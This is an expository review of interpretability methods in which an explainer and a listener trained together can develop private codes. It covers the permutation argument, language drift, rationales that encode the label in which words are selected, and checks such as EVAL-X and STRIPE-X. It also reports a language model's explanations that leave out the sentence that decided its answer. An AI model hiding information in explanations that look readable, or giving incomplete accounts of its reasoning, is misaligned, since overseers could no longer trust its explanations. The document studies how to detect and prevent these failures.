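# Keeping learned explanations in human language: constraints on explainers and listeners trained together

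## Why would an explainer and a listener trained together invent a private code?

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. A neural network computes with long lists of numbers that people cannot read, so researchers try to explain its workings by highlighting parts of the input, listing concepts, or having a second model write sentences. Some methods train two models, an explainer and a listener. The explainer describes what the network decided or represented, and the listener must recover that decision or representation from the description alone. Both models score higher when the listener succeeds, so training does not require example explanations written by people.

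The method's weakness is that the explainer and listener can succeed without using ordinary English. When they train together, they can settle on a private code, using words in a way that the trained listener can decode but that differs from what the words mean to people. A reader may find the messages fluent and still misunderstand what the network did.

### The explanation game

A film-review site might use a classifier to label each review positive or negative. This classifier is the target model, the one to be explained. Suppose it labels this review negative: "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat, though the music is lovely." The explainer receives the review and the label and selects a message, such as the words "drags" and "flat". The listener receives only those two words and guesses the label. The round succeeds if it answers "negative". Over many thousands of reviews, training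 adjusts both models to make success more frequent.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, gave this arrangement a formal shape. Write *x* for an input, *C* for the target model, *E* for the explainer and *L* for the listener, which they call the layperson. The message is *m* = *E*(*x*, *C*(*x*)) and the listener's answer is *L*(*m*). Over a test set of *N* inputs, the communication success rate (CSR) is

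$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The formula compares the listener's answer with the target model's label, whether or not that label is right. If the classifier calls a glowing review negative, the listener succeeds only by answering "negative" too.

The listener can be a person or a machine. Treviso and Martins chose a simple model for the machine listener because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. They also trained an explainer and a listener jointly, using a loss that falls as the listener puts more probability on the target model's label, and warned that a pair trained this way could learn a "trivial" protocol.

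Their framework goes back to the signalling games in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver who cannot observe the state then chooses an act, and both gain if the act suits the state. Lewis wanted to show how signals could acquire meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), he analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem.

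### Why the reward does not depend on meaning

Arbitrariness is easiest to see with two classes and two words. Suppose the explainer sends "good" for every positive review and "bad" for every negative one. Now swap the words, so that "bad" goes out for positive reviews, and let the listener swap them back. The success rates for the four possible pairings are these:

| | Listener takes the words as English | Listener swaps the words |
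|---|---|---|
| Explainer uses the words as English | 100% | 0% |
| Explainer swaps the words | 0% | 100% |

The left-hand column represents a person who reads the messages. This person misreads the swapped code every time, but the code still scores 100% in training, the same as English, because its own listener always reads it correctly. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the same pattern of payoffs for Lewis's game with two states. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that there are two perfect codes because the signals start with no fixed meaning.

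The general argument takes one line. Let σ be any permutation of the possible messages, meaning a rule that replaces each message with another and never merges two into one. Replace the explainer *E* with σ∘*E*, which relabels every outgoing message, and the listener *L* with *L*∘σ⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling before it decodes. For every input the new listener's answer is

$$L(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(m))) = L(m),$$

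exactly as before. Every term in the sum stays the same, and so does the success rate. The training loss stays the same as well, because the message affects it only through the listener's output. Treviso and Martins add a second term to their loss, meant to tie the explainer to the target model's internal representation, but that term does not score the words of the message either.

The number of perfect codes grows quickly with the number of classes. Huttegger shows that a sender's strategy can be part of a perfect code if and only if it uses a different signal for each state. Ten classes and ten words therefore allow 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes, and if each word is the English name of one class, exactly one of those codes matches English. A person who takes each word at face value gets an average of one class in ten right across all the codes, the same as guessing. With about 37% of the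 codes (1,334,961), the person gets every class wrong.

Something close to this has happened in an experiment. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. When the speaker started with no language and learned from the reward alone, the speaker and listener succeeded on 98% of a difficult set of image pairs. People given the same messages succeeded on 50%, the chance level.

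A private code is also hard to leave, because training by small improvements cannot lead from it back to English. In Huttegger's terms, each perfect code is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that either party does worse if it alone changes its strategy. If the explainer with the swapped code used English for one review in ten, the success rate would drop from 100% to 90%. If it used English for every review, the rate would be zero until the listener switched too.

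Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove the relabelling result for cooperative games in general and illustrate the problem it causes with a game about levers. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1.0 every time, but they fail when paired with agents from a separate training run that settled on a different lever. Strangers who cannot confer do best with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, yet training for the highest joint score never selects it. A person who reads an explanation is also a stranger to the pair that trained together. The example suggests that the reward, rather than being indifferent between ordinary English and a code, favours the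 code if it conveys the decision even slightly better.

The permutation argument shows that the reward gives English no advantage, but not that training will end in some other code. Where a pair ends up depends on where it starts. Lewis thought that people often solve coordination problems because one solution is salient, and gave the example of a scarecrow sunk to its chest as a warning of quicksand. Huttegger objects that a signal can stand out in this way only to someone who already finds it somewhat meaningful. For two networks with random initial weights, the word "good" is no different from any other word in the vocabulary. If the networks have already learned English, their first messages will probably be in English, though later ones may not be.

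The argument also assumes that the explainer can send any message for any input. If it can only pick words out of the review, it cannot send "good" about a review that lacks the word, which rules out many of the permutations. Private codes are still possible, however. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that an explainer with access to the label could highlight a full stop in every positive text and a comma in every negative one, or the first word for one class and the last word for the other. Either code is short, uses only text from the review and conveys the label perfectly. Their experiments on beer reviews produced something similar. An explainer that received the predicted label picked out a full stop with the word "looks", and the word "no" twice, from a review that compared a beer's looks to swamp water. The explainer only has to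 pass on a label it already has, and its reward is no higher if the words it picks justify that label.

The problem persists with larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reward one language model for turning another's internal state into text and a second for reconstructing the state from that text. They note that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related to the state. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs of such pairs on synthetic data. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a pair first trained on deliberately false text recovered 68% of the variance in the internal states, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A pair with a normal start recovered 70%.

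### Three kinds of drift

When an explainer starts out as a competent language model, a private code usually develops gradually, as training on a task reward moves its messages away from ordinary language. Researchers call this language drift. Lazaridou and her co-authors divide it into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. An explainer for film reviews might write "The plot is slow" early in training and "plot plot slow slow slow" later, which its listener can still decode. In the cartoon-scene game, a captioning model trained further on the reward alone produced "it is camping camping" with many more repetitions. This kind of drift is easy to detect because a separate language model can score how probable the text is as English. The repetitive captioner's text had a log probability of −442, compared with about −9 for text from the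 same kind of model before reward training.

In semantic drift, the sentence remains grammatical but a word changes what it refers to. The film-review explainer writes "The music is slow" about a review that praises the music and complains about the plot, because "music" now refers to the plot. Lazaridou and colleagues saw one of their speakers use "tree" for the ground. They measured this drift by how probable the message was given the image, and by how many words it shared with human-written captions.

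Pragmatic drift leaves the sentence fluent and true. For example, an explainer and listener might come to use "The reviewer mentions the ending" only for negative reviews. A person would learn nothing about the label from this sentence, because many positive reviews mention the ending too. Lazaridou and colleagues report a real case in which the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. People had to guess, while the trained listener chose correctly. The pair may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat or for a difference in pixel brightness, but a person can't tell from the words.

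They then tested whether pragmatic drift could occur on its own. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image, which guaranteed good English and a true description. When the reward changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, people scored 92% and the trained listener 88%. When it could also change how both models processed images, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. So a speaker limited to true English sentences can still drift, as long as it can choose among them and its partner adapts to its choices.

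The human-machine gap is the trained listener's success rate minus that of people who receive the same messages. It is the usual but imperfect sign of pragmatic drift. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Treviso and Martins' jointly trained pair reached 93.5%, while people reached 58%. But a trained listener that saw no message could recover about 74% of the target model's decisions from the second sentence, so part of a gap may reflect the listener's familiarity with the task's statistics. A gap of zero is not conclusive either, because people and the trained listener can agree on the decision and both be misinformed about the reason for it.

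### Readable, conventional and faithful

An explanation is readable if it passes as ordinary language, conventional if its words keep their usual meaning, and faithful if it accurately describes what the target model computed. These properties are easy to confuse, but an explanation can be readable without being conventional, or conventional without being faithful.

An explainer that writes "A superb cast in top form" for every negative review is readable, but its messages are neither conventional nor faithful. A message can also be conventional without being faithful. For example, the film-review classifier might have learned a crude shortcut, labeling any review under twenty words as negative. If the explainer writes "The reviewer found the plot dull" about a short review that does call the plot dull, the words have their usual meaning and a person who reads them will correctly answer "negative".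 The message is still unfaithful, because the classifier based its label on the review's length.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a version of this failure called the dominant selector. In its invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The explainer could reach its verdict from the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed", which would lead the listener to the same verdict. A reader would see a sensible reason and no sign of prejudice about the subject.

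An explanation can also be faithful without following convention, so the properties do not form a sequence in which each implies the next. Researchers often count a highlight as faithful if the highlighted words were provably the only input that the predicting model received. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a highlight can meet this standard and still convey the label through its position or its punctuation. They call such cases Trojan explanations. To test for them, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. For one well-known highlighting method on film reviews, this classifier recovered the model's decision 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that this shows only that the positions contained information about the decision, not that the model used it.

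The communication success rate does not show whether an explanation is faithful, even when the listeners are people. If the explainer were free to write "This review is negative", any English speaker would recover the decision without learning why the target model made it. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. There is still no agreed test of faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies whose results can differ across tasks and models.

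### Five ways to constrain the pair

Attempts to prevent private codes fall into five groups. Length limits allow the explainer only a few words, often copied from the input, which leaves less room for a code. Fixed vocabularies replace free text with a closed list of words or concepts whose meanings people set in advance. Pretrained listeners start with ordinary English usage, and freezing their parameters while the explainer trains preserves it. In training towards natural language, the explainer imitates human-like explanations before the task reward applies, or is penalized when its word probabilities move away from those of a reference language model. With human feedback, people take the listener's place or judge the messages, so the reward depends at least partly on how a person understands the words.

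## Does limiting how much the explainer may say keep its words meaningful?

Limiting how much the explainer may say seems to keep its words meaningful on some tasks, but it can't guarantee this, because a message long enough to convey the decision honestly is also long enough to convey it in code. Many explanation methods rely on the idea that if the listener receives only two or three words, those words must be the ones that matter. The explainer selects a small part of the input, called a rationale, and the listener has to answer from that part alone. A person can also check a short rationale quickly.

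### Choosing words from the input

A network selects words by giving each word in the input a score and converting the scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, gives every word a nonzero weight. Keeping only the top few words would shorten the message, but a yes-or-no choice is hard to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly, and a slight change usually doesn't alter the selection. Earlier methods drew selections at random and estimated the gradient from the draws, which made training harder.

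Treviso and Martins used sparsemax, a conversion that can give a word a weight of exactly zero. For a list of scores *s*, sparsemax returns the nearest list of valid weights:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - s \rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here Δ is the set of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the threshold τ is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the words "drags", "flat", "lovely" and "music" in the previous section's review score 1.5, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax gives them weights of 0.50, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.07. Sparsemax sets τ to 0.75 and gives them 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so only "drags" and "flat" reach the listener. The weights of the selected words still change smoothly with their scores, so the listener's errors can train the explainer.

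### How much room a few words leave

One of Treviso and Martins' tasks uses pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The target model decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The explainer may select up to four words from the premise, which has 14 words on average. The number of ways to choose exactly four, ignoring their order, is

$$\binom{14}{4} = 1001, \qquad \log_2 1001 \approx 10 \text{ bits},$$

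where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A label with three possible values needs only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Banning common words such as "the" reduces the room but doesn't remove it. If half the premise consists of banned words, 35 selections remain, or 5.1 bits. Even a single word chosen from 14 could carry 3.8 bits. A film review of 280 words allows about 13.8 billion selections of five words, or 33.7 bits, for a label that needs one.

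A length limit alone rules out a code only if it allows fewer messages than there are labels, and then honest messages couldn't identify every label either. The limit restricts a code more when the target model chooses among many outputs. Treviso and Martins also explained a translation system that picks each German word from a vocabulary of about 134,000, and identifying one of those words takes up to 17 bits. Choosing five words from a 20-word English sentence conveys at most 13.9 bits, so the choice of words alone couldn't identify every word in the vocabulary. However, they did not train an explainer and listener jointly on that task.

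These counts measure how much information a code could carry, not how easily an explainer and listener would learn one. In Treviso and Martins' setup, the listener receives an unordered set of words, without their positions in the sentence. A code would therefore have to depend on which words the explainer chose, and the available words change with every premise.

### The joint-training experiment

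Treviso and Martins trained explainers and listeners together on IMDB film reviews and on sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. The target model for both datasets was a recurrent network with attention, which they left unchanged during this training. The listener was a simple model that saw the words the explainer selected and, for SNLI, the whole hypothesis.

The training loss had two terms:

$$-\log p(\hat{y} \mid m) \;+\; \lambda\, \lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

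The first term falls as the listener puts more probability on the target model's decision *ŷ* after reading the message *m*. In the second term, *h* is the average of the target model's internal states over the input, and *h̃* is the explainer's prediction of *h*. As noted in the previous section, the second term does not score the message's words, and an explainer that can predict the target model's internal state can probably work out its decision too.

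They added two precautions against trivial codes. They barred the explainer from using 127 common English words by setting those words' scores to minus infinity. They also hid the target model's decision from the explainer much of the time. The probability of revealing it changed linearly during training and ended at β, which they set to 0.2.

The human test used 200 documents drawn at random from each dataset, with two annotators for each. The annotators saw the selected words as a shuffled word cloud, without knowing which method had produced them, and guessed the label. On the inference task they also read the full hypothesis. They could tick a box if they were unsure. The table gives communication success rates for the jointly trained explainer, for two standard methods applied to the same target model, and for words that people had highlighted.

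| Source of the words | Film reviews: people | Film reviews: machine | Inference: people | Inference: machine | Inference: people unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.75% | 72.5% | 32% |
| Attention weights | 89.25% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 25% |
| Jointly trained explainer | 96.75% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% | 65% |
| Human highlights | – | – | 83.25% | 83.5% | 34% |

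On film reviews, joint training helped both people and the machine. The messages averaged only 2.7 words, and typical ones were "great excellent" and "bland badly something". Annotators were unsure about 12% of them. English already has many words that separate good reviews from bad ones, so the explainer and listener had little to gain by using those words differently.

On the inference task, by contrast, joint training raised the machine listener's success by 17 points compared with the attention method but lowered people's by 14. In one example, the premise describes a woman riding a white horse inside a fence with a cow, and the hypothesis is that the woman is riding a horse. The explainer sent "cow", "horse", "fence" and "inside". The machine listener correctly answered that the hypothesis follows, even though the message mentioned neither the woman nor the riding.

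Treviso and Martins had a check for trivial codes. They counted how often the explainer selected each word across the validation data and computed the entropy of those frequencies, which is low when a few words keep coming back. They then varied β:

| β | Film reviews: machine success | Film reviews: entropy | Inference: machine success | Inference: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.04% | 6.16 | 80.74% | 9.81 |
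| 0.2 | 98.52% | 6.05 | 93.44% | 9.81 |
| 0.5 | 99.68% | 5.63 | 95.81% | 9.45 |
| 1 | 99.92% | 3.72 | 97.49% | 9.01 |

On film reviews, more access to the answer brought higher success and more repetition, as one would expect if the explainer and listener were settling on a few signal words. On inference at β = 0.2, the messages had an entropy of 9.81, higher than the 8.72 for human highlights, so this check did not reveal that people failed to understand them. The film-review messages scored worse on entropy, although people understood them almost perfectly. Every other method, including random selection, scored at least 9.13 on film reviews. Entropy measures repetition, so it can miss cases where the explainer and listener give many different words unusual meanings without repeating any of them often.

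The table also suggests how much the pair gained from the explainer seeing the answer. On the inference task, raising β from 0 to 0.2 increased the listener's agreement with the target model by 12.7 points but its agreement with the true label by only 4.8. Treviso and Martins tested people only at β = 0.2, so it's unclear whether people would have done better with an explainer that never saw the answer.

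### Other reasons people might have failed

Part of the 35.5-point gap on inference may reflect the trained listener's familiarity with the dataset, which gets it to about 74% without any message. The gap therefore does not directly measure a private code.

People may also have scored lower because they guessed the label of the sentence pair, while the success rate counts agreement with the target model, which is right only about 78% of the time. Someone who always gave the correct label would score about 78%, 15 points below the machine. The annotators matched the true label on 70% of items and the target model on 58%. This difference in task can't explain the whole result, because annotators faced the same difficulty with the attention method's words and still reached 72%.

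Length is another possible explanation. The attention method sent four words, while the jointly trained explainer averaged 2.8. But the human highlights also averaged 2.8 words, and people reached 83.25% accuracy with them. That comparison favors the highlights, because the researchers had removed all pairs with a neutral label, leaving two possible answers instead of three, and because the highlights were meant to explain the true label.

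Chance is a weaker explanation, because sampling error with 200 items is about 7 points either way, much less than the gap. Results from two annotators are still limited evidence about people in general, and these two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, against 0.91 for the film-review pair).

Joint training probably favoured words that were less useful to people, since I find it hard to explain the fall in human success otherwise. The pair may have invented meanings or merely exploited statistical quirks of the dataset, and a test with an independently trained listener would help to settle which.

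### When the choice of words is the message

The usual argument for selection is that the listener sees only the selected words, so those words must be responsible for its answer. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) gives this argument when describing the standard two-player method, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016. In much of this work, the listener predicts the true label, and there is no separate target model.

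A selection carries information both through what the selected words mean and through the fact that the explainer selected them. The full-stop-and-comma code and the first-word-and-last-word code from the previous section work entirely in the second way. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example in which an explainer shows a patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour when it points to a cold. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but a listener who knows the rule diagnoses the patient correctly as often as someone with the whole record.

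Their definition makes this exact. Let *v* be the set of selected positions, *a* the values found there, and *E*ᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly *v*. An explanation encodes the label *y* if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a,$$

which means that the selection still gives information about the label once the selected values are known. If the patient is 180 cm tall, that figure says almost nothing about pneumonia. Learning that the explainer chose to show it settles the matter.

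*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that the 2016 method, when trained to select very short passages from beer reviews, tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the explainer and listener could use some colours to signal a good review and others a bad one. Such a code would be harder to spot than one made of punctuation, because a reader could easily take "dark-brown" for a real reason. Whether or not they used such a code, the method generalized poorly, with 76.4% accuracy on held-out reviews against 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

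The same paper gives three conditions for a good rationale. Here, *X* is the full text, *R* is the selected words, *Rᶜ* is the unselected words, and *H* is entropy, meaning the remaining uncertainty about the label.

- Sufficiency requires the selected words to predict the label as well as the full text does: *p*(*Y* | *R*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*).
- Comprehensiveness requires the leftover words to be less informative by some margin *h*: *H*(*Y* | *Rᶜ*) ≥ *H*(*Y* | *R*) + *h*.
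- Compactness limits the number of selected words and the number of separate pieces they form.

A code that sends a review's first word for one label and its last word for the other is sufficient and compact, and fails only on comprehensiveness. If the explainer sends "The" to mark a review as negative, the leftover words still include "drags" and "flat", which another reader could use to identify the review as negative.

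### A third player that reads the leftovers

To enforce comprehensiveness, the researchers added a third model that tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The explainer pays a penalty of

$$\max\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{selected}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{leftover}} + h,\ 0\},$$

where each 𝓛 is the prediction loss of the model that reads those words. The penalty disappears only when the third model's loss exceeds the listener's by at least *h*. The explainer therefore has to help the listener while leaving little for the third model. The researchers prove that a selection meeting all three conditions minimizes the combined loss. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a selection, or that one exists within a given word limit.

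They tested the third player on two kinds of explainer, the original 2016 design and a version that first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to select words. The second version therefore already has an answer it can encode in its selection. The table gives accuracy on reviews of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected, and on classifying the relation between two entities in a sentence into one of 19 classes, with about six.

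| Explainer | Beer: selected words | Beer: leftover words | Relations: selected words | Relations: leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Original, with third player | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Predicts first, with third player | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

Without the third player, the explainer that predicted the label first gave its listener 87.0% accuracy on beer reviews, almost the same as the full text (87.1%). The words it left out still gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the words left out by a random selection, so the explainer had conveyed the label while leaving out most of the evidence. Adding the third player lowered accuracy on the left-out words by 12 points and the listener's accuracy by less than 2 points. On a related set of beer reviews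 where people had marked the relevant passages, the share of selected words inside those passages rose from 68% to 86%.

A human test gave a more modest result. Two evaluators read only the leftover words from beer reviews and guessed the sentiment. They were right 63.5% of the time with the original design and 58.0% with the full three-player method, where 50% would mean nothing useful remained. The share of texts they judged to have too little information for an answer rose from 43.5% to 54.0%. On a question-matching task from a forum for the Ubuntu operating system, the third player made little difference to the leftovers. Selected and leftover words scored 48.55 and 48.37 on the same ranking measure. The researchers point out that these questions contain more informative words than the explainer could easily include.

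Puli and colleagues identify a deeper weakness in checking leftover inputs. Take three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. With probability 0.9, the label matches *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. An explainer shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never shows *c*. The leftover values don't help predict the label any further, so the explanation passes. It still encodes, because the choice between *a* and *b* reveals *c*. Someone who knows the explainer's rule can predict the label 90% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who knows only the value of the chosen coin. Puli and colleagues prove that two established evaluation methods based on leftover inputs give this explanation a perfect score. The third player makes essentially the same check, so it would miss the problem too.

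### Testing whether the selection encodes the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together, and produced perhaps the plainest example of encoding. When they let one of these methods, L2X, select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel can't show a digit's shape, but with 784 pixels to choose from, the selector can easily signal which of the ten digits it is by the position of the pixel it picks.

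They also proved that limits on length can encourage this. Suppose the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes. If the training objective penalises each selected feature, the optimal solution selects at most one. A code can convey the class with one feature, but a genuine explanation may need several, so the penalty favours the code.

Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator trained on inputs where a coin flip decides whether each feature is removed. Because the removal is random, the pattern of gaps carries no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn from the values that remain. Given only the single pixels L2X selected, the evaluator was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains why random removal is essential: an evaluator retrained on the explainer's own selections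 can learn a code hidden in the positions of the removed features and reward the explainer for using it.

The same idea can produce better explanations. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random selections and then train the selector to help that predictor, which never adapts to the selector's choices. On digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% under its own predictor, lower than L2X's, but 86.7% under the independent evaluator, far higher than L2X's. The researchers also showed two radiologists explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some with an enlarged heart, and asked them to rank four methods by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

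Even this approach can fail when the limit is too tight. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, so a full explanation needs both the colour and the relevant picture. When they restricted REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant picture on every image and left out the colour that had determined its choice. EVAL-X did not reliably detect such cases. It gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode, but a word or feature limit can make that score unattainable, and an encoding explanation may then score highest among those the limit allows.

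Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

The expectation measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. With a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. The paper uses α = 20. In practice, other models have to estimate both terms, and poor estimates can lead to wrong conclusions.

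The researchers applied the measure to Llama 3, a language model not trained with a listener for this purpose. Each short review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and then either ended or told the reader to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for all the words on which it had based its selection. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 at which they conclude that an explanation encodes. In such a message, "hollow" keeps its ordinary meaning and a reader would recover the right sentiment, but would not learn that a later sentence could have reversed it.

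Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the listener can start the problem by itself. They trained an explainer to select about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for choosing useful words. A listener trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A model trained on full reviews managed only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The listener's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that the listener had overfitted to accidental patterns. In normal training, though, the explainer would earn a reward for sending more of those patterns, which could turn them into a code.

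Liu and colleagues' remedy is an attacker that searches each review for words that will make the listener give the wrong answer. If the listener treats a full stop as a sign of a good review, the attacker can find one in a bad review too. Training then teaches the listener to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. Liu and colleagues report better rationales than recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the usual criterion, which rewards a selection for the information it gives about the label and so gives full marks to a perfect code, with one based on how the network uses its input.

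The problem persists in more capable networks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared small recurrent networks with BERT, a pretrained language model, on reviews of a beer's aroma. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, to score how well each selection matched passages that people had marked. The basic method scored 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. On 47.7% of test reviews, the BERT version predicted the label correctly from a selection that included at most a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words. They attribute this to BERT mixing context into every word's representation, which makes relevant and irrelevant words harder for the explainer to distinguish. Their modified method scored up to 17 points higher than earlier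 methods that used pretrained models.

Experts may also reject an explanation that meets the three conditions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) tested a method that enforces sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness, using it to explain the outcomes a model predicted for decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The legal experts disagreed with the extracts. The fault may lie with the model rather than the method, since a faithful explanation of bad legal reasoning should look wrong to a lawyer.

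### What short messages lose

A word taken out of its sentence can mislead even if its meaning hasn't changed. One review in Treviso and Martins' examples described a film as "not too bad" and later as not highly recommended. The jointly trained explainer's message included "bad" and "highly". Their ban on common words makes this problem worse, because the standard list they used includes "no" and "not". Another reviewer expected the worst but came to like the film and called its action great. The explainer sent "great" and "worst", and the machine listener wrongly classified the review as negative.

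Selecting longer passages preserves more of the sentence, including negations and qualifications, but it also gives the explainer more possible selections and the reader more to read. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes compactness as a preference for consecutive fragments over single words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares explanations built from the most influential sentence, the most influential individual words, or both.

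Safeguards against encoding also have drawbacks. On synthetic data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases. But up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for two of the three joint methods. On images of digits, its accuracy was 4 points lower than that of a model given the whole image.

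Treviso and Martins accept that comprehensive explanations could help to prevent trivial codes, but object that they are longer and more tiring to read. They point out that people usually explain an event by picking a few causes instead of listing them all. They also found that the listener's success first rose and then fell as messages got longer, since a message containing every word of the input doesn't show which ones influenced the target model.

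Their argument works well for film reviews, where two strong adjectives are often enough. It is weaker when the meaning of one piece of evidence depends on another. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level makes heart imaging the relevant test, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the X-ray is shorter and may convey the prediction perfectly, but a doctor reading it won't learn why the prediction didn't rely on heart imaging. A reward for recovering the prediction gives the explainer no reason to mention the troponin result as well.

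## Does a fixed vocabulary keep the meaning of each word fixed?

A fixed vocabulary does not by itself keep the meaning of each word fixed. A closed list of symbols limits how many different messages an explainer can send, much as a length limit does, but each symbol can still mean anything. A closed list of concepts with labelled examples helps fix meanings, because training then penalises the explainer for calling an animal striped when it has no stripes. Even so, the explainer's messages often carry extra information, especially information that the list has no word for.

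### Symbols without labels

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied symbols with no preset meaning, using a question-and-answer game. The answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 64 objects. The questioner can't see the object but must find two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then guesses the two attributes. Both agents gain 1 point if both guesses are right and lose 10 otherwise.

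The symbols had no meaning at the start. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar attributes in new ways.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Both attributes right, training objects | Both right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
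| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, as in a codebook. Such a codebook has no entry for objects absent from training, which explains the poor result on new objects.

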